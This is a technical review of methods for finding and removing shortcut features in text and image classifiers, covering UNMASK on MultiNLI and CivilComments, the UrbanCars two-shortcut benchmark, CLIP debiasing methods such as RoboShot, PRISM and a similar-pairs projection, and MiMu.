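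In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a small transformer as the first model, with 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. They added its scores to BERT's during training and dropped them afterwards. This method, called a product of experts, works much like the logit adjustment in uLA. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but its accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%.

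A list of a model's errors doesn't show which shortcut caused them. To find out what the small model had learned, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 of its most confident errors by hand. The model had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all of which had a negation word in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, most of which had high word overlap between premise and hypothesis. UNMASK is meant to describe shortcuts like these automatically.

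### The negation pattern, stage by stage

Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to BERT and RoBERTa-base. Tracing one pattern, negation words in the hypothesis, shows how the pipeline works.

#### Proposing patterns

The language model GPT-4o receives 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it proposes up to five surface patterns that recur but shouldn't be needed for the task, and writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites it where necessary.

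On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the pipeline removed faulty code and near-duplicates. One of them checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "no", "not", "never" and "didn't".

#### Filtering by statistics

The pipeline runs every test on all 5,000 examples and compares the results with the class labels. It uses 70% of the examples to select patterns and the other 30% to confirm them. For the negation pattern, the published rates imply roughly these counts in the smaller part:

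| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 158 | 139 |
| Without one | 342 | 861 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158 to 139 with a negation word and 342 to 861 without one. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{158/139}{342/861}\approx 2.86$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. In their introduction, Ravuru and Srivastava give 2.86 for the word "never", but their tables show that this figure is for the whole list.

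The 172 patterns and three classes give 516 associations to test, and about 26 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The pipeline therefore uses a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests, and it requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts of the data. It then merges patterns that usually occur together and keeps the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

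#### Testing whether the model uses the pattern

A high odds ratio describes the data, not the classifier, so the pipeline first checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" unusually often for examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. All ten patterns passed this check on both models, but something else that accompanies negation words could produce the same result.

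The main test therefore edits the text. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears but the right class stays the same. The Python code checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then classifies the new pair without knowing which class GPT-4o intended. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit $x'$ of an example $x$, the pipeline measures

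$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x')-p(y_k\mid x)$$

where $y_k$ is the class that goes with the pattern. It counts a pattern as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

For the negation pattern, 421 examples had accepted edits, and BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 7.9 points on average. The pattern also held for RoBERTa.

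#### Forming groups

The same code supplies group labels for the training set. For negation words, it produces six groups much like those Sagawa and colleagues defined by hand. The pipeline balances the groups for each confirmed pattern and pools the resulting examples.

### Nine patterns on BERT, six on RoBERTa

The ten patterns include the known shortcuts. These six show the range:

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Shift on BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
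|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
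| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same patterns confirmed in all three training runs. The three that only BERT used all involve contradictions. RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than 3 points when GPT-4o removed them. Statistics on the data set alone couldn't have revealed this difference between the models.

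A high odds ratio doesn't in principle guarantee that a model uses a pattern, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row, but this example is weak evidence for that. The odds ratio of 10 seems to rest on about six validation examples, five of them contradictions. The editing test had only 27 pairs and, by the paper's own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. BERT's average shift was nearly as large as for negation words. Every hypothesis with this pattern also contains a word from the negation list, and BERT does use those words. Too little data is therefore a more likely explanation for the result than BERT not relying on the pattern.

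### What an edit changes besides the pattern

Negation is relevant to language inference, whereas a forest is irrelevant to naming a bird. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if the feature were replaced. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is seldom sufficient for a contradiction but often necessary, so even an ideal model has to use it.

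*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) argues that a feature can help predict a label even when changing the feature would not change the label.

Deleting "not" would be a poor test, because a good model should change its answer. UNMASK avoids this problem by rephrasing the pair to keep the contradiction without using the listed words. But rephrasing introduces new words and constructions, and the model may respond to those.

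To remove the word overlap pattern, GPT-4o has to leave the two sentences with at most two words in common, counting words such as "the" and "is". That usually means rewriting most of a sentence, which may make the entailment harder to recognise. Some of the 15-point fall could come from this added difficulty.

An edit can also leave the shortcut in place. In Ravuru and Srivastava's worked example, the original hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version states that they "cannot use the pagoda form". The pipeline treats this as free of negation because "cannot" isn't on its list of 21 words. The list also omits "nobody", which Gururangan and colleagues identify as a strong sign of contradiction. Such gaps would make the measured shift too small.

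#### The audit of 100 edits

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from the toxicity data set CivilComments. The edits preserved the correct label in 94 cases and removed the pattern in 98. Of the six that didn't preserve the label, five were from MultiNLI and one was from CivilComments.

A 10% failure rate on MultiNLI matters because the shifts are small. If one contradiction in ten became neutral, and BERT correctly lowered its probability of "contradiction" from 95% to 5% for those pairs, the average would fall by 9 points without any shortcut. That is more than the 7.9-point fall for negation. The true effect of label errors is probably smaller, because the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But five audited edits per pattern are too few to estimate the failure rate for negation alone.

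BERT was also trained on the original examples and their labels, so it may be less sure about any new wording. A useful control would rewrite the same sentences but keep the pattern. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address a similar problem for models that score chatbot answers. They have a language model rewrite each text twice, so that both texts being compared are rewrites.

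RoBERTa's results suggest that editing alone does not explain all of the shifts. It had the same training data and edits as the other model, yet its predictions hardly moved for three of the patterns. The tests are therefore good evidence of a difference between the two models, but the exact size of each shift is uncertain. The pipeline also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the shift measured for one pattern can include the effects of others.

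### Retraining on MultiNLI

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns in several retraining methods. The method that worked best on HANS was a product of experts that also gave more weight to examples in underrepresented groups. The helper model's only input is whether each pattern is present. HANS accuracy rose from 52.41% to 64.99% for BERT and from 74.48% to 78.56% for RoBERTa. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself fell by at most 1.2 points for BERT.

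UNMASK does improve BERT, but from a low baseline. Utama and colleagues' ordinary BERT already scored 61.5%, and their method reached 69.7% without identifying any patterns. Sanh and colleagues' method scored 68.8%, averaged over the two halves of HANS. UNMASK's advantage over these methods is that a person can read and check its patterns, not that the final model is more robust.

The three types of non-entailed pair in HANS show how much of the shortcut remains:

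| Non-entailed pairs, BERT | Ordinary training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in another order | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| Hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | 5.3% | 34.7% |

The average over the three is about 37%, still below the 50% that guessing would give. The first figure after retraining also varied a lot over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. These averages imply that accuracy on the entailed half fell from about 99% to 93%, although Ravuru and Srivastava report that it stayed above 97%.

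Ravuru and Srivastava tested a much simpler search, using the ten single words most closely associated with the classes in a plain product of experts. This reached 60.5% accuracy on HANS, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's patterns in the same method. Single words therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from UNMASK's patterns, though their result comes from only one run.

### CivilComments and the limits of a new head

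On CivilComments, the best method was DFR-style last-layer retraining, using UNMASK's patterns instead of hand-made groups. It raised WGA over the 16 overlapping groups from 58.97% to 71.84% on BERT, and from 55.66% to 72.12% on RoBERTa. The published figure for DFR with hand-made groups is 70.1%, so UNMASK's patterns appear to work about as well. UNMASK's lead of 1.7 points on BERT is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.9, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't rerun DFR with hand-made groups in their own set-up.

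Six of the ten patterns contain words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientation. Together they cover all eight of the data set's identities except "male" and "female". UNMASK found them without using identity labels.

Finding the identities may account for only a small part of the improvement. The top ten single words on this data set were all insults and covered none of the eight identities, yet groups based on them raised WGA to 64.8%. When Ravuru and Srivastava put single-word candidates through UNMASK's statistical filter, WGA rose to 68.2%, and this rise was more than two-thirds of the full gain. Balancing the classes probably explains much of this, since Liu and colleagues found that class balancing alone matches Group DRO on CivilComments. A control with balanced classes and no patterns would show how much the patterns add.

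The results also depend on the retraining method. When BERT was retrained with a product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, below the 69.3% from single words. UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments that mention an identity, but less accurate on toxic ones.

#### Why the same step failed on MultiNLI

Retraining only the head didn't help on MultiNLI. With BERT, ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4 points and WGA over the six negation groups fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the difference between MultiNLI and CivilComments to the kind of shortcut. In CivilComments, identity words push the model towards one class, "toxic", and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well. A new head can give less weight to the part of the feature vector that represents identity and leave the rest alone.

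Word overlap is harder to correct this way. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" contain the same words, so a model has to represent who called whom to tell them apart. If the encoder's final vector doesn't make that distinction clear, no choice of weights in the head can recover it. The MultiNLI patterns are also associated with three different classes, so a change that weakens one shortcut may disturb another.

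Negation is a further difficulty because the model needs it. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for all confirmed patterns from BERT's features, MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 15 points. Joshi and colleagues had already found that removing a necessary feature from a model's representation harms its performance.

This explanation fits HANS better than it fits the negation groups. DFR with hand-made negation groups reached a WGA of 74.7% on MultiNLI, so a fixed BERT encoder can contain enough information to correct that shortcut. UNMASK's version pooled examples balanced for nine patterns and took them from training data that BERT had already learned. Either choice could have caused the collapse. The procedure was also unstable. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried DFR's original settings on BERT, MultiNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs.

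Tests on the edited texts did not reveal the failure. Retraining the head reduced BERT's average shift by 62%, about as much as retraining the whole network on the same groups. A model can respond less to a pattern and still be worse at the task, so the shift alone is not enough to judge a repair.

SCER, the method in Park, Kim and colleagues' *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), also changes the encoder. It takes groups that share a class but differ in the spurious feature and finds the difference between their average feature vectors. During training, it penalises a head whose weights point along that difference. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, SCER had the highest WGA for BERT on the negation groups, 73.9%. But it used the standard hand-made groups, so this result doesn't depend on UNMASK's discoveries.

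### Sentiment words and insults

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where the task is to tell positive from negative. The statistical stage selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which are core features because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to recognise. Of the patterns it could test, the editing test confirmed none of the five on SST-2, a set of short excerpts, and none of the eight on IMDB, a set of long reviews. The average shifts were 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

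They expected this result and take it as evidence that the test rejects features that belong to the task. A more cautious reading is that the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT recognised it. An IMDB review averages 231 tokens, so it can lose "terrible" and still contain plenty of criticism. BERT may well use "terrible" when it is there. Deleting single patches from a Waterbirds background is a weak test for the same reason.

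The insults in CivilComments show that the test doesn't reliably reject core features. UNMASK selected a pattern for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest shift of all. Yet insults are real evidence of toxicity, much as "terrible" is real evidence of a bad review. The large shift shows that BERT relies heavily on particular words and may miss politely phrased abuse, but it doesn't show that those words are irrelevant to toxicity.

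Editing can therefore show that a model uses a feature, but someone still has to decide whether the model should use it. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that the labelled data can't settle this, and testing the model's behaviour doesn't settle it either.

### Preference data for reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers and stands in for human judgement when developers train or evaluate the chatbot. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It contains prompts with preferred ("chosen") and rejected answers, divided into six subsets. The strongest or most typical findings were:

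| Subset | Pattern in the answer | More often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | Refusal of a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

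In the sixth subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model, although they describe these findings as known biases of reward models. The patterns show only how chosen and rejected answers differ in this benchmark. The strongest association, with refusing to reveal personal information, may reflect a core feature, since refusing is often the right answer. Another pattern, the names of houses from *Harry Potter*, probably appeared because a prompt asked for one.

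Long answers were more often rejected in these subsets, so a reward model that favours long answers, which is the usual concern, would do badly on them. The benchmark would therefore expose that bias rather than encourage it.

Two later methods work with actual reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. After tests with edited answers, it identifies six features that the model may be rewarding wrongly. It then adds such features to rejected answers, without improving their substance, and trains reward models to keep scoring the better answer higher. This made three reward models more robust to superficial features. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only a reward model's last layer, much as DFR does for a classifier. It sets the size of the correction for each new data set, but people list the suspect attributes in advance.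 Chatbots trained with the corrected models were less wordy and less prone to flattery.

### Human knowledge in the language models

Every UNMASK pattern has to fit into a line of code. This works for word lists, lengths and counts, but not for a sarcastic tone, a political slant or a topic that writers can express in many ways. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the pipeline can't detect such shortcuts. When it finds nothing, as with the instruction-following subset, there may be no shortcut, or there may be one that no simple rule can describe.

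They call the pipeline fully automated, and it works without group labels. But they give GPT-4o a definition of the task and ask it for patterns that arise from biases in data collection. GPT-4o decides which patterns those might be, using knowledge of language it learned from human writing. In Kuhn and colleagues' image pipeline, a human reviewer could make this judgement about a cluster of patches.

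On MultiNLI the help may be quite direct, because GPT-4o's training data very probably included some of the papers published since 2018 on the data set's negation and overlap shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava say the pipeline independently rediscovered these shortcuts, but GPT-4o may have reproduced them from its training data. They also repeated the discovery stages with gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download, and eight of its ten patterns resembled GPT-4o's. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one company's service, but the second model was probably trained on the same papers. A stronger test would use a new data set with a planted shortcut that nobody has written about.

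## UrbanCars: what happens when there are two shortcuts

Most of the image experiments so far involve one known spurious feature. Real photographs often contain several, and a model that loses one may turn to another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this with UrbanCars, a data set with two planted shortcuts. (They are a different team from the one behind CHORD.)

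### Two planted shortcuts

Each UrbanCars picture shows a car in the centre, a background scene and a smaller object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars have a city background, and 95% have a city object such as a fire hydrant or a stop sign. Country cars have forest, field or desert roads and farm animals at the same rates. The two matches are independent of each other, so both hold for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of each class. With the 4,000 training images per class listed in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the groups are:

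| Background | Object | Share of each class | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 190 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 10 |

The 500 test images are spread evenly over the eight groups, which gives about 62 per group.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on this data and reported how far accuracy fell when one or both features conflicted with the class. Subtracting these drops from each method's average accuracy gives:

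| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| SUBG | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after 1 epoch | None | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
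| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after 2 epochs | None | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |

Group DRO with background labels made the network less dependent on backgrounds and more dependent on objects. SUBG with object labels had the opposite effect, and a larger one. It cut the training set to about 800 images in which the object no longer predicted the class, but the background still matched the class in 95% of them. The resulting network correctly classified about a third of images whose background conflicted with the class, whatever the object was, so it was mostly classifying backgrounds.

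Gradient starvation would predict this. Once the background stops being useful, the gradient goes to the next easiest feature, which in UrbanCars may be the hydrant rather than the car.

Accuracy on images where both features conflict still rose slightly in each case. A reader looking only at worst-group accuracy would therefore have seen a small improvement and missed the growth of the other shortcut, so Li and colleagues report the drops separately.

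Labels for both shortcuts solve much of the problem, but the groups become tiny. With both sets of labels, SUBG kept 10 images per group, or 80 in total, and its average accuracy was only 71.1%.

Just Train Twice fails because its first model's reliance on each shortcut changes during training. After one epoch, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of the validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first model's errors are therefore mainly on images with unusual backgrounds if training stops after one epoch, and more of them are on images with unusual objects if it stops after two. Li and colleagues also added a second biased network to Learning from Failure, hoping that each would find a different shortcut, but all three accuracy drops were slightly larger than in ordinary training.

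Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, creates some training images with swapped backgrounds and others with swapped objects. It trains a separate head on each kind of image, and a small classifier sets the weight of each head. Accuracy was 90.8% when the background and object both conflicted with the car label. But the method requires knowing both shortcuts in advance and having outlines of the cars and objects. Li and colleagues also used validation WGA over all eight groups to choose when to stop training, even for the methods that train without shortcut labels.

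The same paper reports the effect on ImageNet, where the evidence is weaker. For example, a watermark raised accuracy on the "carton" class by 30 points without training on images with altered textures, and by 36 points with it. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images.

### Naming the shortcut in words

Several recent methods try to remove shortcuts from large pretrained models such as CLIP without retraining them. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. It can classify a bird without task-specific training by checking whether the image's vector is closer to that of "a photo of a waterbird" or "a photo of a landbird". A spurious feature that someone can describe in words therefore has a direction in this space, and a method can remove that direction from the image's vector without anyone having to label individual images.

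RoboShot, from Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, asks a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. If the answer is "water background" and "land background", the difference between their text vectors gives a direction $v$. RoboShot then subtracts the part of the image vector $x$ that lies along it:

$$\hat x = x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

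It also strengthens features that the language model lists as useful. Adila and colleagues illustrate the subtraction with a landbird on water. Let the first coordinate be positive for water and the second positive for a landbird. The image is (0.7, 0.3), the "waterbird" caption is (0.4, −0.6) and the "landbird" caption is (−0.4, 0.6). The image scores 0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird", so it is wrongly classified as a waterbird. Suppose the language model's direction for water is slightly off, at (0.9, 0.1). Removing the image's component along that direction still leaves (−0.02, 0.22), which scores 0.14 for "landbird" and −0.14 for "waterbird".

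Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, use the language model to write whole scene descriptions that pair every class with every suspected attribute. PRISM then learns a linear map of the shared space. The map brings descriptions of the same bird on different backgrounds together, and keeps descriptions of different birds on the same background apart. A cheaper version, PRISM-mini, puts the text vectors of the attributes into the columns of a matrix $A$ and removes all of their directions at once:

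$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

PRISM raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2%, but its results depend on which language model supplies the suggestions. On CelebA, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 84.0% with suggestions from GPT-4o, but lowered it to 58.9% with suggestions from a Llama model. Molahasani and colleagues also report which value of one setting gave the highest worst-group accuracy, a comparison that requires group labels.

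### Why naming both shortcuts was not enough

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested these methods on UrbanCars. They kept CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder frozen and classified its features both with a linear head trained on the UrbanCars training set and by comparing them with captions. They also tested FairerCLIP, which makes the features as independent as possible of an attribute that a person names, and SEM, which suppresses parts of the caption vectors that respond to many unrelated captions. The version of SEM they used needs no named attribute.

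| Method | Who names the shortcuts | WGA, linear head | WGA, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nobody | 38.71% | 0.00% |
| RoboShot | Language model | 8.06% | 0.00% |
| PRISM | Language model | 3.23% | 1.61% |
| PRISM | Expert, correctly | 17.74% | 30.65% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 11.29% | 6.45% |
| PRISM-mini | Expert, correctly | 20.97% | 9.68% |
| FairerCLIP | A person | 8.06% | 58.06% |
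| SEM | Nobody | 38.71% | 61.29% |

With a trained head, every method that changed the image features did worse than leaving them unchanged. SEM changes only the captions, so its linear result is the same as the uncorrected one. PRISM's 3.23% is two images out of 62, compared with 24 for the plain classifier.

Part of the problem is that the language model had to infer the shortcuts from its training. That training can suggest that trucks often appear on country roads, but not that someone has pasted a cow beside them. Naming both shortcuts correctly raised PRISM's score to 17.74%, still less than half the plain classifier's.

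Mertia and colleagues explain the rest geometrically. They measured the background and object directions in CLIP's text space and found a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. If a method removes one of these directions, the other keeps $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of its length, and a newly trained head can rely on what remains. Removing more directions can also remove information about the car.

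The overlap is a good explanation for why removing one shortcut leaves the other, but it can't fully explain the failures when both are named. PRISM-mini's formula removes every direction that any combination of the named attributes could produce, however much they overlap. The remaining traces of the background and the object must be ones that their text vectors don't capture, and a head trained on skewed data will use them. Lost class information probably matters too, because PRISM's overall accuracy with the correct names was 67.94%, well below the plain classifier's.

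The class names may have made this loss worse. The expert's descriptions call the classes "urban car" and "country car", so the wording separates the classes in almost the same way as it separates the backgrounds. Names such as "sedan" and "pickup truck" might have helped the text-based methods. FairerCLIP's 58.06% with captions also shows that a method that names the shortcuts can still beat the plain classifier, at least under one way of classifying.

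### Pushing similar pairs apart

Mertia and colleagues' alternative doesn't name the shortcuts. They noticed that the background affects CLIP's features almost as much as the class does. Pairs of UrbanCars images with the same class and the same kind of background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average falls to 0.589 when only the background differs and to 0.584 when only the class differs.

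If two images from different classes are unusually similar, they therefore probably share a background, an object or both. Mertia and colleagues checked this with the shortcut labels, which the method itself doesn't use:

| What a pair from different classes shares | All 16 million pairs | The 986 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
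| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |

At least one shortcut is present in 94.8% of the selected pairs, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. The method uses them as follows:

1. Compute the frozen encoder's vector $x_i$ for every training image.
2. Collect a set $\mathcal P$ of pairs from different classes whose cosine similarity is above a threshold $\tau_{\text{push}}$.
3. Collect a set $\mathcal Q$ of pairs from the same class whose similarity is below another threshold, $\tau_{\text{pull}}$. These often differ in ordinary ways, but some differ in the spurious feature.
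4. Learn one matrix $W$ that pushes the first set apart and pulls the second together.
5. Classify the transformed vectors with a new linear head or with captions.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\;s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\;m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

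The margins $m_{\text{push}}$ and $m_{\text{pull}}$ determine how far each pair moves, because a pair stops contributing to the loss once it reaches its margin. $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. It has about 590,000 entries, compared with roughly 300 million parameters in the encoder.

For a small example, suppose an image has two features, one for the car and one for the background:

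| Image | Original vector | Vector with the background halved |
|---|---|---|
| Urban car in a city | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Country car in a city | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.4) |
| Urban car on a farm | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.4) |

The two cars with city backgrounds belong to different classes, but their similarity is 0.28. The two urban cars, which share a class, have a similarity of −0.28. With $m_{\text{push}}=0$ and $m_{\text{pull}}=0.2$, the city pair contributes 0.28 to the loss and the urban pair 0.48, for a total of 0.76. If $W$ halves the background feature, the similarities become −0.38 and 0.38, and the loss is zero. Nobody had to label the second feature as background. A third feature for the object would shrink in the same way if similar pairs shared it.

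A linear head could in principle undo much of this by giving the background twice the weight. The method probably works because a head tends to learn large signals first, and $W$ makes the car's signal larger relative to the others. $W$ therefore changes the features' availability, in the sense used earlier for ordinary training.

### How well the similar-pairs method works

On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from the plain classifier's 38.71% to 81.18% with a linear head. It was also 81.18% with captions, almost 20 points above SEM. Overall accuracy with the linear head was 90.59%.

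The caption result, an average over three runs, is less certain than its standard deviation of 2.28 points suggests. The supplement lists a single run on the same balanced data at 66.13%, far outside that range, and Mertia and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their supplementary run with the linear head, at 83.87%, is much closer to the main result.

Both parts of the loss matter. WGA with the linear head was 48.39% without the term that pulls images of the same class together, and 6.45% without the term that pushes classes apart. But removing the margins along with the second term gave 61.29%.

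The choice of encoder also had a large effect. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, had a WGA of 80.65% with a plain linear head and no correction. The similar-pairs method raised this to 83.87%, a difference of two test images. Someone who can choose the encoder might get most of the benefit by replacing CLIP. The text-based methods can't work with DINOv3 because it has no text encoder.

Mertia and colleagues tested three more data sets, each with one shortcut. BAR contains photographs of six actions, each with a typical location. BFFHQ contains faces to classify by age, with a demographic attribute as the shortcut. The share of bias-conflicting training images appears in brackets, and "best other" is the best competing correction method:

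| Data set | Plain linear head | Best other, linear head | Similar pairs, linear head | Best other, captions | Similar pairs, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR (1%) | 70.42% | 81.69% | 83.10% | 76.06% | 87.79% |
| BAR (5%) | 78.87% | 83.10% | 84.51% | 76.06% | 87.79% |
| BFFHQ (0.5%) | 78.00% | 83.20% | 84.00% | 88.40% | 88.00% |
| BFFHQ (5%) | 92.00% | 92.80% | 95.87% | 88.40% | 95.47% |
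| Waterbirds (5%) | 73.67% | 70.64% | 80.01% | 77.41% | 81.95% |

The method's lead is much smaller on BAR, BFFHQ and Waterbirds than on UrbanCars. On BAR with a linear head, it leads by 1.41 points, which seems to be a single image in a group of 71. On BFFHQ at 0.5% with captions, SEM does slightly better. On Waterbirds with a linear head, FairerCLIP has higher overall accuracy, 89.71% compared with 89.35%.

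PRISM's published WGA on Waterbirds, 84.2%, is also higher than the similar-pairs method's 81.95%. Mertia and colleagues got only 67.91% when they reran PRISM, but they used a different evaluation protocol and a version of CLIP that takes larger images, so the two PRISM results aren't directly comparable.

### What the method still needs

The method uses no group labels for training, but it needs a class label for every training image. It also has two thresholds and two margins, which Mertia and colleagues chose separately for each data set using validation images. They don't state which score they used to choose them. If it was WGA, they used group labels at this step. Even average accuracy would have helped on UrbanCars, because its validation set is balanced, so relying on either shortcut lowers average accuracy.

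The method also needs bias-conflicting images. If every urban car were in a city and every country car on a farm, no pair from different classes would share a background, and the most similar pairs would be similar for other reasons. On BFFHQ, the method's WGA rose from 84.00% to 95.87% as conflicting images became more common. Mertia and colleagues present this rise as a strength of their method, but the plain classifier improved slightly more, by 14 points.

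Finally, the method assumes that whatever makes images of different classes look alike is irrelevant to the task. Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In the version of the coloured digits where colour is the stable feature, the most similar pairs from different classes might well share a colour, and the method would then weaken colour when it should keep it.

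### Collars, ties and jewellery on CelebA

When Kuhn and colleagues applied the token-deletion pipeline from their bandage and X-ray marker tests to CelebA, they also found several shortcuts at once. They had expected the suspicious patches to capture gender, but the patches showed the colour of clothes, jewellery and neckties, as well as shirt collars on men. A language model's summaries of the patches added long hair, lipstick and glasses.

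In the supplement, Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a replication of the UrbanCars finding that a model replaces a lost shortcut with another. They used CelebA's 40 attribute labels to confirm that the features were correlated in the data. However, they report no accuracies after the deletion, so there is no measure of how much the model's reliance on any feature grew.

A simpler explanation for the missing gender patches is that a 16-by-16-pixel patch can show a tie or an earring, which carry information about gender, but not gender itself. The pipeline may have found several visible pieces of one shortcut rather than a series of replacements. In either case, deleting the patches that show ties would leave those that show collars. The pipeline removes patches from one cluster at a time, so a user would have to repeat the search and judge each new set.

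### Spreading a transformer's attention

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to weaken several unknown shortcuts in a transformer at once. It trains two copies of the same network. The first, the source model, has an extra penalty on the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the right answer. This discourages confident mistakes, which the researchers treat as a sign of shortcuts. The second, the target model, learns from both the class labels and the source model's probabilities. During the target model's training, MiMu hides a random 10% to 20% of the attention positions so that the model can't depend on one fixed region. It also keeps the remaining attention weights close to the source model's.

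Zhao and colleagues tested this with ViT-Large on nine broad ImageNet classes, after adding a different watermark to each class. The test images had a background from a random class, a watermark from another class, or both:

| Method | Ordinary images | Random background | Random watermark | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.96% | 77.08% | 73.57% | 74.19% |
| Just Train Twice | 98.06% | 77.32% | 74.17% | 74.48% |
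| MiMu, source model only | 97.51% | 79.52% | 80.74% | 77.94% |
| MiMu | 97.82% | 80.21% | 80.36% | 78.68% |

MiMu improved accuracy on all three altered test sets, with no sign that the model relied more on one shortcut as it relied less on the other. Most of the improvement was already present in the source model, so the penalty on confident mistakes seems to account for much of the gain. Accuracy is still about 18 points lower on images with a random background than on ordinary images.

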